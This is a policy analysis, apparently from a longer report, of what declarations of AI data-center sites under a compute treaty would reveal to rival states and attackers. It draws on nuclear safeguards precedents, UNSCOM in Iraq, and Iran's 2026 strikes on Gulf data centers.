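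The guidelines include a sample declaration for a research center in an imaginary country called Ruritania. The declaration has 26 entries, 22 for buildings and four for security gates. One entry is for the cafeteria, and another is for a building with 500 square metres on its main floor, 250 in a partial basement, and shielded rooms for examining irradiated fuel. The entry for the security services gives the building's floor area and notes "managed access", which means the state may control what inspectors see there as long as the inspectors can still check for undeclared nuclear work.

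A similar declaration for a mixed AI campus might list one building as two floors of AI servers, the next as ordinary cloud servers and a third as offices. A rival would learn which buildings held AI servers, something satellite images often can't show on such a campus. The rival would also learn whether a building had a basement, but not where any rack stood.

The IAEA wants these descriptions mainly to check that nobody is using a declared site's staff, equipment and services for secret nuclear work nearby. An AI inspectorate would have a similar reason to ask about every building on a campus, since a hidden cluster could share a declared cluster's power supply. It might also want more detail than the IAEA does, because it would start with no design information. States give the IAEA that information about their nuclear facilities separately and need not repeat it in these descriptions.

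The table compares what a rival could learn from public sources, from a declaration modelled on Article 2.a.(iii), and from inspectors who shared what they saw.

| Information | Public sources | Building-by-building declaration | On-site inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines of buildings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Power and cooling equipment outside | Mostly | Separate structures only | Yes |
| Use of each building | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
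| Floor area, including basements | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Floor plans of halls | Occasionally, in permit files | No | Partly |
| Network and control systems | Rarely | No | Partly, depending on how inspectors check the chips' use |
| Security arrangements | Rarely | Gates and security buildings | Partly |

### The American declaration that leaked

In May 2009, the US Government Printing Office accidentally published a draft of the country's first Additional Protocol declaration on its website. The 266-page draft covered hundreds of civilian nuclear facilities and activities and included 14 diagrams, one of which showed part of a building that held highly enriched uranium.

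The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, investigated. GAO's *Managing Sensitive Information* (2009) reports that officials from the agencies that compiled the draft saw no sign that its release had harmed national security, because most of the nuclear information was already public. The Energy Department asked its laboratories to review their security but did not increase it at any site. Among the facilities licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, only a Florida power station expressed concern, about its spent fuel pool. Satellite images already showed the building housing the pool, and the operator decided that its existing security was sufficient.

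This is reassuring, but the evidence is fairly weak. The agencies did not formally assess the damage, and they were judging a document they had written themselves. They had also checked beforehand that it contained nothing classified or of direct national security significance, as Congress required. The United States could set such limits because, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, it had no treaty obligation to adopt the protocol. A compute treaty covering nearly every AI chip, like the MIRI draft, would give governments much less freedom to keep sensitive sites off the list.

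The officials still thought the draft should never have become public, because it brought so much information together. One security official called it "a one-stop shop for information on U.S. nuclear programs". FAS, which had found the draft online and reposted it, disagreed, and expressed surprise in *GAO: Release of Nuclear Document Caused No Damage* that GAO had accepted the label "sensitive" when publication had done no harm. But GAO was writing only seven months after the leak, and a rival state might keep such a list for use in a war many years later. The State Department now tells Congress not to print these declarations or post them online, according to GAO's record of its recommendations.

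### Cyberattacks and insiders

Cyberattacks and insider sabotage depend most on information that outsiders rarely have, such as network diagrams and guards' routines. A declaration like Ruritania's would contain almost none of this information.

A rival may be able to learn a site's internal layout without a declaration. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, a Gladstone AI report, Harris and Harris (2025) spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists and visiting data centers. They found serious weaknesses in the physical security, computer security and supply chains of American AI development, and concluded that China had almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories. If so, Chinese intelligence may already know more about the inside of some sites than any declaration would reveal.

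Harris and Harris rely heavily on unnamed insiders and argue for much tighter security, so their claim about "all" the laboratories deserves some caution. A spy at an AI developer may also not know much about the buildings, because developers often rent their computing power and the landlord may tell them little about its control systems or guards.

Inspections would bring another group of people into these buildings, some perhaps chosen by the rival. The inspectors would have a legitimate reason to ask how the site worked.

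### What UN inspectors learned in Iraq

The best-known case of inspectors' knowledge reaching military planners is from Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations set up a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to eliminate the country's banned weapons programs. More than 7,000 inspectors served in it over seven years, according to *The Case of the Spies Without a Country* (Weiner 1999). In December 1998, UNSCOM reported that Iraq was still obstructing its work and withdrew its inspectors. The United States and Britain then bombed Iraq for four days in Operation Desert Fox.

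A month later, the defense analyst William Arkin wrote in the *Washington Post* article *Desert Fox Delivery* (1999) that UNSCOM's mission folders, the files inspectors prepared for searching particular buildings, had become the basis of the folders used by American pilots and missile crews. Of the 100 targets on the 1998 target list, 49 belonged to Saddam Hussein's regime and only 13 were associated with chemical weapons, biological weapons or missiles. Installations connected with protecting Saddam made up a fifth of the list, whereas American forces had hit only two such installations in 1991.

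Little of this concerned internal layout. Planners had learned which security unit occupied which barracks, and which building contained the office of Saddam's chief of staff. An honest building-by-building declaration could reveal the same kind of information. The closest thing to a floor plan was UNSCOM's catalogue of missile-plant equipment that Iraq would have struggled to replace.

The inspectors' information may have determined whether American forces attacked some buildings at all. General Anthony Zinni, who commanded the operation, allowed strikes only on sites that planners had identified with high certainty. According to Arkin, planners left out suspected chemical and biological production sites because they could not identify them precisely enough. Officials at the time instead cited the danger to civilians.

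Conversino (2005), in *Operation DESERT FOX*, agrees that planners benefited from UNSCOM's knowledge of Iraq's weapons programs and security forces. He adds that the inspectors had recorded where the hard-to-replace equipment was inside the plants. But his notes cite only Arkin for this, and Arkin's article mentions the equipment but not its location. So Conversino doesn't independently confirm Arkin's account, and the equipment's location, the detail most relevant to internal layout, is the least certain.

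*'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that the Clinton administration admitted only to receiving intelligence from the inspectors, which it called a by-product of their mission. UNSCOM's director, Richard Butler, said that the commission had never spied for anybody. A State Department spokesman denied that the United States had worked with anyone at UNSCOM to collect information in order to undermine the regime. That denial left open the possibility that the United States had collected the information to find weapons and then used it against the regime.

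It is also unclear how much of the information came from ordinary inspections. TIME reports that inspectors obtained scanners from Israeli intelligence to listen to the radios and mobile phones of Iraqi security units. Weiner adds that in March 1998 UNSCOM adopted an American eavesdropping system that only a handful of people from four English-speaking countries could fully access. Inspectors who only counted equipment would have learned much less about Saddam's guards.

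American officials confirmed that information had passed from the inspectors to Washington, but the evidence that it shaped the target list comes mostly from Arkin. He had the list and had communicated with almost a dozen officers and analysts who knew about the planning. His account is plausible, but it doesn't show how many targets American intelligence could have found without UNSCOM.

The better information did not make the strikes decisive either. Shortly afterwards, the Washington Institute, an American think tank, warned that the damage would depend on whether Iraq had moved people and equipment out in time, and that many machine tools survive bombing. Zinni later estimated that the attack had set Iraq's missile program back two years, partly because many of the buildings had not been empty. But according to Conversino, American investigators found after the 2003 invasion that missile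 work had sped up once the UN inspectors were gone. The inspectors did not return for four years.

Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the cause is a conflict between proving compliance and protecting security. This conflict was especially sharp in Iraq. The former inspector Scott Ritter pointed out that Saddam's bodyguards also hid the weapons, so inspectors could not investigate the hiding places without learning how Iraq protected him.

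### Keeping inspectors' knowledge from becoming a target file

Inspectors at an AI campus could face a similar difficulty if the same cluster served both commercial customers and a country's armed forces. Checking that the cluster did only permitted work might reveal what it did for the military.

Some of the methods Baker and colleagues propose for checking how chips are used would also require much more access to a site than a declaration would. Network taps would intercept the data that chips exchange, sensors would record the chips' power use, and inspectors could interview staff. Whoever installed a tap would need to know how the chips were connected. A compromised device might leak secrets or give an attacker a way into the network.

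Baker and colleagues therefore want both sides to vet the taps and sensors thoroughly and restrict what they can do. They also suggest analysing the data confidentially in small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure. Much of this technology does not exist yet. Interviews would need less preparation, but an employee asked about a cluster's work might also reveal details of the building that inspectors don't need.

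Negotiators could also borrow managed access from the nuclear agreements. Inspectors might, for example, count the chips in a hall but stay out of the rooms that house its security and control systems. The host country would then have to show in some other way that it was not hiding chips in those rooms.

The inspectorate in the MIRI draft could not withhold anything from the United States or China, so the host's best protection would be to make sure inspectors never recorded a detailed plan of the site.

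## Which rivals would a declaration help, and what do the 2026 Gulf attacks show?

Iran is the first country believed to have deliberately attacked commercial data centers in wartime. Unlike most of the rivals discussed so far, it is not a superpower and has only a handful of military satellites. It also had no compute declaration to work from. Its 2026 attacks in the Gulf are the best evidence so far of how much an attacker needs to know, although little has become public about what Iran knew.

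### The attacks and threats of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Before dawn the next day, Iranian Shahed drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates that belong to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Another strike damaged a third AWS data center, in Bahrain. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defense institute RUSI, attributes the Bahrain damage to debris from a nearby strike, but Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, quotes an Iranian news agency that called the attack there deliberate.

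AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are separate data centers with their own power, cooling and network connections. Customers who use several zones can normally keep running if one fails, but the drones hit two of the UAE's three zones. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports that the attacks disrupted about 60 AWS services. Water from the fire-suppression systems added to the damage. People in the UAE lost access to banking, payment and delivery apps, and Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions.

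On March 11, Tasnim, a news agency linked to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), published a list of about 30 places in the Middle East that it called "enemy technology infrastructure". The same day, a missile that was apparently American or Israeli hit the data center of a state-run bank in Tehran. On March 31 the IRGC threatened 18 companies by name. Most were American, but Anadolu Agency (2026) notes that they included G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi.

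Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* cites a report of another drone strike on an Amazon data center in Bahrain on April 1 and an Iranian claim to have attacked an Oracle data center in Dubai on April 2. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point reports damage to the Oracle site.

On April 3 an IRGC general released a video threatening to destroy the Stargate site in Abu Dhabi, a one-gigawatt AI cluster that OpenAI and its partners are building. According to TNW (2026), he said Iran would strike if the United States carried out its threats against Iranian civilian infrastructure. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports the strike never came.

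A ceasefire agreed on June 17 collapsed in July, and Iran attacked Amazon's facilities in Bahrain again. ICT Business, citing the conflict monitor ACLED, dates the strikes to July 18, 21 and 24. The IRGC called the attack a response to the American bombing of an unfinished nuclear power plant (Tom's Hardware, *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*). In September, AWS said it could not restore its Bahrain facility or one of its UAE zones (Hindustan Times, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*, 2026). Customers who had kept data only in that UAE zone lost it.

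### What did Iran know, and how?

No published evidence shows how Iran located the buildings. AWS names the regions it serves but does not generally give street addresses. Still, analysts can recognise many large data centers from above, and FAS tracked the construction of another in the UAE using mostly free images.

Iran also had better images than its own space program could provide. The Irish Times' *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases* (2026), a Financial Times report based on leaked Iranian documents, says the IRGC agreed in 2024 to pay about $37 million for a Chinese-built satellite with a resolution of about half a metre, compared with about five metres for the IRGC's best earlier satellite. In March the IRGC used it to photograph American bases before and after attacks. It also photographed a container port, an aluminium smelter, and a power and desalination plant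 in the Gulf, but the report mentions no data center. China called the story untrue, according to Prothom Alo's *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases, FT reports*.

Russia also aided Iran during the war, as America's top general, Dan Caine, confirmed. The Middle East Institute says this aid included satellite images for targeting American forces. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes an analyst who saw signs of good intelligence in Iran's precise hits on radars. But this evidence concerns military targets, and Iran may have found the data centers some other way.

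Iran's choice of one of the two sites it hit in July suggests that it knew more than the name on the building. Batelco, Bahrain's main telecoms operator, runs the site, and Amazon keeps equipment there as a tenant. A satellite image would not show Amazon's presence, but a press report or a local informant could reveal it.

Iran probably knew much less about what the data centers did. Iranian state television said the IRGC had attacked them "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis, finds it unclear how bombing a building could reveal that. The wording may be a translation problem, since The Intercept understood the aim as highlighting the centers' role. Either way, RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the United States or Israel used these sites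 for military work.

There is no public evidence that the data centers attacked in the Gulf handled American military work. American rules normally require cloud companies to keep government data in the United States or on military premises. In DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare*, an Air Force contractor says that AWS keeps its classified and sensitive government work in the United States, but that less sensitive data could have been in the Gulf. Amazon did not answer the question directly. Iran did know that Amazon sells cloud services to the American military, which is public knowledge.

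The March 11 list was also broad, mixing offices with data centers. *‘Enemy technology infrastructure’* (Desmarais, 2026) describes entries for the Tel Aviv offices of Palantir, Amazon and Microsoft, an Nvidia engineering center, and offices of Oracle, IBM and Google. The list also contained Amazon data centers in the UAE, two of which Iran had already hit. The Intercept says it also included Microsoft and Google data centers. According to All Israel News, some entries were advertising sales offices. A planner trying to reduce a country's computing capacity would have little reason to attack those, and anyone could have found most of the office addresses online.

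### Were the data centers targets of convenience?

The Georgia Tech article suggests that Iran may have hit these data centers simply because it could. They are large and fairly fragile, and have no air defenses of their own. By early April, Iran had launched thousands of missiles and drones at the UAE and Bahrain. Four had struck data centers, and others had hit airports and hotels.

RUSI thinks it highly likely that Iran chose the UAE data centers deliberately. It lists several possible motives, including frightening off investors, hurting the American companies that support the US stock market, and disrupting daily life. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, also sees a deliberate attempt to make investors nervous. Convenience could also have played a part, if Iran wanted to hit a famous American technology company and chose whichever of the company's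 buildings was easiest to reach.

The July strikes support this reading. Amazon had moved its customers out of Bahrain long before, and its public status page listed the region as unavailable. Tom's Hardware reports that the new attack seems to have had no effect on Amazon's services. An attacker trying to cut computing capacity would have had little reason to bomb buildings that were already offline, but one that wanted to retaliate in public might have bombed them anyway.

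A compute declaration would have helped an attacker like this very little, because any well-known American data center would do. But if Iran mainly wanted to do the most financial damage, a declaration could have helped it. At the MIRI draft's price of about $31,000 per H100-equivalent, a building with 50,000 of them would contain about $1.6 billion of hardware, and it might look much like a less valuable building nearby from the outside. Interceptors stopped about 95 percent of Iran's drones up to May 6, according to Soliman's figures, so Iran had reason to care where the rest landed.

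An attacker that took the laws of war seriously would also have needed to know what the data centers were used for. Just Security explains that a data center is a lawful target only if it contributes to military action and attacking it offers a definite advantage. If in doubt, the attacker must presume that it is civilian. RUSI points out that cloud companies do not disclose who their customers are or where they host each customer's work. A declaration that showed military use could remove the doubt and make a lawful attack possible, while one that reliably showed civilian use would rule it out. Neither seems likely to have changed Iran's decision, since it attacked while the data centers' use was still in doubt.

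### Cloud sites and frontier campuses

The buildings that Iran hit were cloud data centers serving banks, shops and governments. None was a frontier training campus, so the lessons may not fully carry over to attacks on one. A cloud company can move many of its customers to another region within days or weeks. A developer that lost a campus with several hundred thousand of the newest chips might have nowhere to move its training run, so a rival would gain more from choosing the right campus. The rival would also need to find out where the run was.

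Iran was also already at war with the countries it attacked, so hitting a data center did not mean starting a war. A rival considering an attack on a campus in Texas or Inner Mongolia would have to weigh retaliation from a nuclear power. The threat of retaliation made confirmation valuable in the earlier example of a rival that was only 70 percent sure of its target, but Iran had far less to lose from a mistake.

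The Stargate site in Abu Dhabi is closer to a frontier campus, but Iran's restraint there is hard to interpret. Iran may have held back because it judged that the condition attached to the general's threat had not been met, because it feared the American response, or because it doubted that its missiles would get through. The site was still under construction, so a strike in April might have destroyed few chips. Iran could have learned from a declaration of installed chips when an attack would do more harm.

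Iran did not need a declaration to find the site. The companies had announced the project, and reporters had photographed a model of it. The video opened with a blurred satellite view of the desert, then switched to sharp night-vision footage of the campus under the words "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google." Particle News, a news digest, describes that footage as simulated. If so, the video doesn't show that Iran had good images of the campus.

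### When companies stopped selling images

The war also tested whether governments can take away part of what an attacker can already see. *US Satellite Firm Blacks Out Iran War Images Per US Government Request* reports that on March 6 the American company Planet Labs began delaying new images of the Gulf states by 96 hours. It later extended the delay to 14 days. *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026) reports that on April 4 the company stopped general access to images of the region taken since March 9, and said it expected to withhold them until the conflict ended. It would release individual images only for urgent needs or in the public interest.

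Planet Labs said the US government had asked all image suppliers to do the same. Its competitor Vantor told Reuters that the government had not contacted it, but it was already restricting access to parts of the Middle East under its own rules. These rules limit who can order new pictures or buy old ones of places where American and allied forces operate or where adversaries are attacking.

These limits probably hindered Iran more in checking the results of its attacks than in finding data centers. Planet Labs withheld only images taken after the war began, so buildings that were already there in 2025 still appear in older ones. In GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026), Carlos Gonzalez of the investigative group Bellingcat says that older images still help investigators locate something, but that without recent ones they take longer to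 establish what has happened to it.

Iran had other suppliers of satellite images anyway. After the July strikes, the IRGC published high-resolution satellite images of the damaged data centers in Bahrain. According to OODA Loop's summary, Bloomberg checked the IRGC's claims against less detailed images from Europe's free Sentinel-2 satellites, which showed damage at both sites but not how bad it was.

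Amazon's announcements also helped anyone who wanted to assess the damage. Its status page reported which zones were down, because customers needed to know, and in September the company said which ones it could not restore. American doctrine treats such functional damage as difficult to judge from images. A cloud company can hardly hide this damage from millions of users, but an AI developer could lose a training cluster and say nothing for months.

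Restrictions on satellite images make a declaration more valuable to a state that relies on commercial suppliers. When a war begins, a government can ask an American company to stop selling images, but the state would still have any list of sites that the government had declared to it in peacetime.

### Superpowers, image buyers and armed groups

The same declaration would be worth different amounts to different recipients, as the table shows in outline.

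| Recipient | Likely baseline | Main gain from a declaration | Main obstacle to an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superpower with its own satellites | Nearly all the largest campuses and rough estimates of their capacity | Current use, chip types, and which buildings on a mixed campus hold AI chips | Fear of retaliation |
| State that buys images | Well-publicised campuses and whatever it has chosen to photograph | A list of places to photograph, already ranked by capacity | Range and air defenses |
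| Armed group | Well-publicised sites and what a friendly state passes on | Little, if any well-known site will do | Weapons and access |

A list of large campuses would mostly confirm what China and the United States already know, but both have the weapons to act on finer details such as chip types and use.

A state like Iran can buy a satellite, but one satellite can photograph only a small part of the world each day, so its operators have to choose where to point it. Epoch's researchers found Amazon's Mississippi campus only after a newspaper had named the county. A declaration would give such a state a few hundred addresses to photograph and show which sites mattered most. It would save the most work on sites in countries that publish few permits and have little independent press. For sites in the United States, an attacker could start with Epoch's free catalogue, which already covers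 many of the largest.

Armed groups can also get outside help with targeting. The Irish Times article cites a Financial Times report that Chang Guang, a Chinese satellite company with military ties, had given images to the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, to help them attack ships in the Red Sea. Those images had to be recent because ships move, whereas a data center stays in one place. A group that wants to hit a data center for its symbolic value could use a newspaper article and would not need a ranking by chip count.

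An armed group acting for a state might choose its targets more carefully, because its sponsor could want a particular site destroyed without taking the blame. The sponsor's knowledge would then matter more than the group's.

Distance also affects the risk. The Modern War Institute article argues that most American and Chinese data centers are protected from all but the most aggressive attacks because they are inside their own countries. The UAE's data centers are within reach of cheap Iranian drones. If the UAE joined a treaty like the MIRI draft, its entries would go to Washington and Beijing, but it would have no right to see the American and Chinese entries in full. The countries in most danger from a leak might therefore have the least say over who holds the list.

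### How a list given to one state reaches others

A government that declares its sites to a rival also has to consider whether the rival would share their locations with its partners. Russia gave Iran satellite images during the 2026 war, and Chinese companies appear to have supplied images to both Iran and the Houthis. This doesn't prove that China would share a treaty register, which it might want to keep secret to protect its own sites. But a state that already passes targeting information to its partners could easily include the locations of declared sites. The United States fought this war alongside Israel and would also be tempted to share such locations with its partners.

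Such sharing would be hard to prove. If China told Iran about one data center in the Gulf and Iran attacked it, investigators would struggle to show that the address came from the register, because Iran could have found it in satellite images or the press. The more public sources already show, the more easily a state can deny a leak. An attack on a site that appeared in no public source would be more suspicious.

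Declarations could also reach an attacker through theft or carelessness. The Government Printing Office put the draft American nuclear declaration online by mistake. Compute registers would have more holders, since the declaring government, the inspectorate and at least one rival would each keep a copy. If each holder had a 5 percent chance of a leak every year, and the risks were independent, the chance that at least one of three holders leaked within ten years would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79 percent. With one holder it would be 40 percent. Nobody knows the true yearly risk, but even a small one would add up over the life of a treaty.

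A list of this kind has already leaked from a private company. In October 2018, WikiLeaks published an internal Amazon document from late 2015, marked highly confidential, that gave the addresses and some operating details of more than 100 data centers in 15 cities across nine countries. WikiLeaks also put them on a map. Until then, Amazon had told the public little more than which regions it operated in. Many of the buildings belonged to other companies, so a passer-by might not have known that Amazon was inside.

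A rival intelligence service probably learned little from the document about Amazon's largest campuses, but the document linked the company to rented buildings that an outsider would have had to investigate one by one. The addresses of existing buildings remained useful after the leak, but the list did not include any site that Amazon opened later. Amazon launched its Bahrain region in 2019 and its UAE region in 2022, so the list could not have led Iran to them.

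### Is a compiled list worth more than its parts?

The American officials who called the leaked nuclear draft a "one-stop shop" thought a compilation could be sensitive even if most of its contents were public. The US Department of Justice had examined the same question in 2000, when it assessed whether to put chemical-accident data on the internet.

About 15,000 industrial sites had sent the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) plans for handling dangerous chemicals. Each plan described a worst-case accident, including how far a toxic cloud or explosion might reach and how many people lived within that distance. The EPA had intended to publish the plans so that residents would know about nearby dangers and companies would have a reason to reduce them. In 1999, Congress delayed publication of the worst-case data and called for an assessment of the risks and benefits.

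The Justice Department concluded that posting the data online would increase the risk of attack. People could already find much of the information elsewhere, but only site by site and with some effort. A searchable national database would let an attacker abroad anonymously compare all 15,000 sites and pick the one where a release would harm the most people.

The Justice Department was therefore more worried about attackers comparing targets than RAND, which doubted that attackers look for the best one. Iran's actions in 2026 fit RAND's view, but the Justice Department's concern would apply to a state trying to remove as much of a rival's computing capacity as possible with a limited number of weapons. A declared chip count would help such a state compare targets, just as the population figures would have helped an attacker choose among chemical plants.

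A complete list helps a rival rank a country's AI sites by size. If a country has 100 sites and a rival has time to investigate only ten, chosen at random, the largest one it finds will on average rank about ninth in the country, since (100 + 1) ÷ (10 + 1) ≈ 9.2. To be sure of finding the largest, the rival would have to investigate all 100 or obtain the list.

The largest AI campuses are also the most publicised, so a rival that looked into only ten sites would probably pick several of the biggest rather than choose at random. Epoch has already published a ranked list of many of these campuses. An attacker therefore already has most of the benefit of seeing them compiled in one place, and a declaration adds less for these campuses than the Justice Department's reasoning would suggest. Nobody has published a comparable list of a country's other sites.

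With a complete list, the rival would also be sure that it had not missed a campus that could take over the work of those it destroyed. This helps only a rival able to attack most of a country's large campuses, which excludes armed groups and probably Iran.

In 2000, the American government responded by keeping the individual facts available but making them hard to compile. Rules issued that August let the public read the worst-case data on paper in federal reading rooms. Readers could take notes but not make copies, and could look up only ten sites a month outside their own area. At that rate, one reader would have needed 125 years to look up all 15,000 sites.

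Negotiators could try something similar with a compute declaration. A government could openly declare its total number of chips and hand over the site entries sealed, then unseal a few at a time as inspectors chose sites to visit. If a rival found a data center that wasn't among the unsealed entries, it could ask whether a sealed entry covered it. But this method wouldn't keep a short list secret for long. With 100 large campuses and ten inspections a month, the rival would have the whole list in less than a year, and it would probably ask to see the biggest sites first.

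## Does a declaration reveal more about smaller sites?

Most AI sites missing from public catalogues are small. A rival might fail to recognise one even in a good satellite image, so the rival would probably learn something new from its entry in a compute declaration. But a small site holds few chips, so a rival has less reason to attack it.

### How outward signs fade with size

Koopmanschap and Barten describe what AI sites of different sizes would look like if their owners did not try to hide them. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat. Removing it takes rows of tall cooling towers or a large plant of water-cooled chillers, equipment that is economic only above 5 to 10 megawatts. The computers would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower,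 but only 3 percent of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside such a small building would look odd.

A site of 1,000 H100-equivalents needs no cooling towers. Manufacturers' standard designs for 1 megawatt use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or beside the building. Many hospitals and hotels have the same chillers. A site of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container with outdoor units like those of an ordinary air conditioner.

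| Site size (H100-equivalents) | Power draw | Cooling visible from outside | Ordinary sites that resemble it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW or more | Dozens of large chillers or rows of cooling towers | Few; smelters and the largest cryptocurrency mines can draw as much power |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers or a large chiller plant, on a small building | Few by appearance; by power, several hundred data centers or more, plus factories and cryptocurrency mines |
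| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices and thousands of data centers |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A few ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of commercial buildings in the United States alone |

Power draw is a poor guide to what even a large site does. American government statisticians have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some drawing up to 500 megawatts, and these run day and night like AI data centers. The number of possible AI sites grows quickly as smaller sites are included. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide that draw more than 0.1 megawatts, and supermarkets and cold stores also use power around the clock.

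The table assumes about 1 kilowatt per H100, but newer chips do more computing with the same power. A 10-megawatt site would have the capacity of about 7,200 H100s at the ratio of computing to power that Epoch AI estimates for Colossus 1 in 2024, and about 14,100 at the ratio for Google's newest building in Omaha. If a treaty fixed its declaration threshold in H100-equivalents, the smallest buildings on the list would need less power with each generation of chips and so become harder to recognise.

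### Clymer's classifier

The evidence that satellite images can identify data centers above 10 megawatts comes mainly from one experiment. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer published a classifier, a program that judges from images whether a building is a data center. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. One of the 0.5-megawatt sites was a university cluster.

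Four sites are too few to show that small data centers are undetectable. A program that recognised half of all small sites would miss all four about 6 percent of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts (roughly 3,000 to 10,000 H100s), so the method could start to fail anywhere in that range.

The perfect score above 10 megawatts is also hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many large sites Clymer tested. If there were 20, a program that recognises 86 percent of such sites on average would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting all 20 right.

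They also don't report how often the program mistook other buildings for data centers, which matters in a search of a whole country. If it wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce 1,000 false leads, about as many as there are data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, by the estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite.

A single analysis can show that detection is possible at 10 megawatts, but not that it is impossible below that. Intelligence agencies may also have better methods. Treating 10 megawatts as a size at which images have worked is therefore safer than treating it as the smallest site a superpower could recognise.

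Epoch AI's catalogue misses many sites below 100 megawatts, so there are probably many between 10 and 100 megawatts that an analyst could identify from a satellite image but nobody has listed publicly. For these, a declaration would mainly save a rival the work of searching. For a 1-megawatt site, it might give the rival information they could not have found by searching satellite images.

### How the declaration threshold changes the answer

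The number of small sites on the list depends on the declaration threshold, and proposals vary widely. The MIRI draft would cover clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten also compare plans by Anthony Aguirre and by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, which set limits in operations per second. Converted at the H100's 16-bit speed, the plan by Miotti and colleagues would require a licence from about 100 H100s and ban clusters above about 10,000. Aguirre's two limits are ten times higher. These limits are for licences and bans, not declarations to a rival, but negotiators could use the same figures for declarations.

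Dividing the total stock of AI chips by a threshold gives the greatest number of sites the threshold could cover. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the world's stock of Nvidia, Google and Amazon AI chips at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, so at most 157 sites could each have held 100,000 H100-equivalents.

| Declaration threshold (H100-equivalents) | Most sites possible worldwide, December 2025 | What the list would add to the baseline |
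|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 157 | Very few new addresses |
| 10,000 | 1,570 | Many sites that a rival could recognise but may not have looked for |
| 1,000 | 15,700 | Sites that resemble hospitals and offices from above |
| 100 | 157,000 | Containers and single rooms |
| 16 | About 981,000 | Clusters of a few servers, which no satellite could pick out |

The real numbers would be much lower, because large campuses hold a big share of the chips. The stock of chips has grown since then. But the division shows why two treaties that both require states to declare AI sites could reveal very different amounts.

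A declaration also gives a rival information about the buildings it leaves out. Suppose American analysts suspect that a building in China holds 150,000 H100-equivalents, but China's declaration, which has a threshold of 100,000, omits it. If the Americans trust the declaration, they know the building is less important than they thought. If the threshold were 16, the omission would mean the building held practically no AI chips. A low threshold therefore helps a rival rule out buildings as well as find them.

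### A thousand small sites or one campus

A thousand sites of 1,000 H100-equivalents each have the same total capacity as one campus of a million, which is about the size of the Stargate campus in Abilene. Declaring the small sites would reveal far more new information than declaring the campus. To compare the value of these declarations to an attacker, we can multiply each site's capacity by the chance that the attacker did not already know about it. The chances below are illustrative assumptions.

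| Site size (H100-equivalents) | Assumed chance that the rival already knows the site | Average capacity newly revealed per entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 98% | 20,000 |
| 100,000 | 90% | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 950 |

Under these assumptions, the entry for the campus reveals about 20 times as much capacity on average as the entry for a small site, even though the rival almost certainly knows about the campus already and not about any particular small site. The small site's entry would reveal more only if the rival was already over 99.9 percent sure of the campus.

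Declaring small sites helps an attacker even less if it can strike only a limited number of places. Suppose a country has one campus of a million H100-equivalents and a thousand sites of 1,000 each, and a rival already knows the campus and 50 of the small sites. A rival that can attack ten places will choose the campus and nine of the 50. A complete list would not help it destroy more capacity, because it already knows more small sites than it can attack. The list would help only a rival that can attack more than 51 places, and each attack beyond the 51st would remove 1,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.05 percent of the country's total.

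A rival attacking a small site would still need a weapon and would risk retaliation, so the difficulty and risk would not be a thousand times lower than for an attack on a campus. Many small clusters are also in universities, hospitals and office buildings, where an attack could kill many people for very little military gain.

Some small sites are more important than their total capacity would indicate. A cluster of 1,000 H100s used for secret military work could matter more to a rival than a much larger one that runs a chatbot. A register of addresses and chip counts would list the military cluster among thousands of unremarkable ones, and the rival would still have to find out which one it was. If the declarations also said what each cluster was used for, the rival could identify it from the register.

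### How well does training across many sites work?

Small sites would matter more if developers could combine them to train a leading model. In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every step, which requires very fast links. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced a training method called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then sends its changes to a coordinating program, which combines them and returns the result. Epoch AI says sites can take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which reduces the traffic between them by a factor of up to 500.

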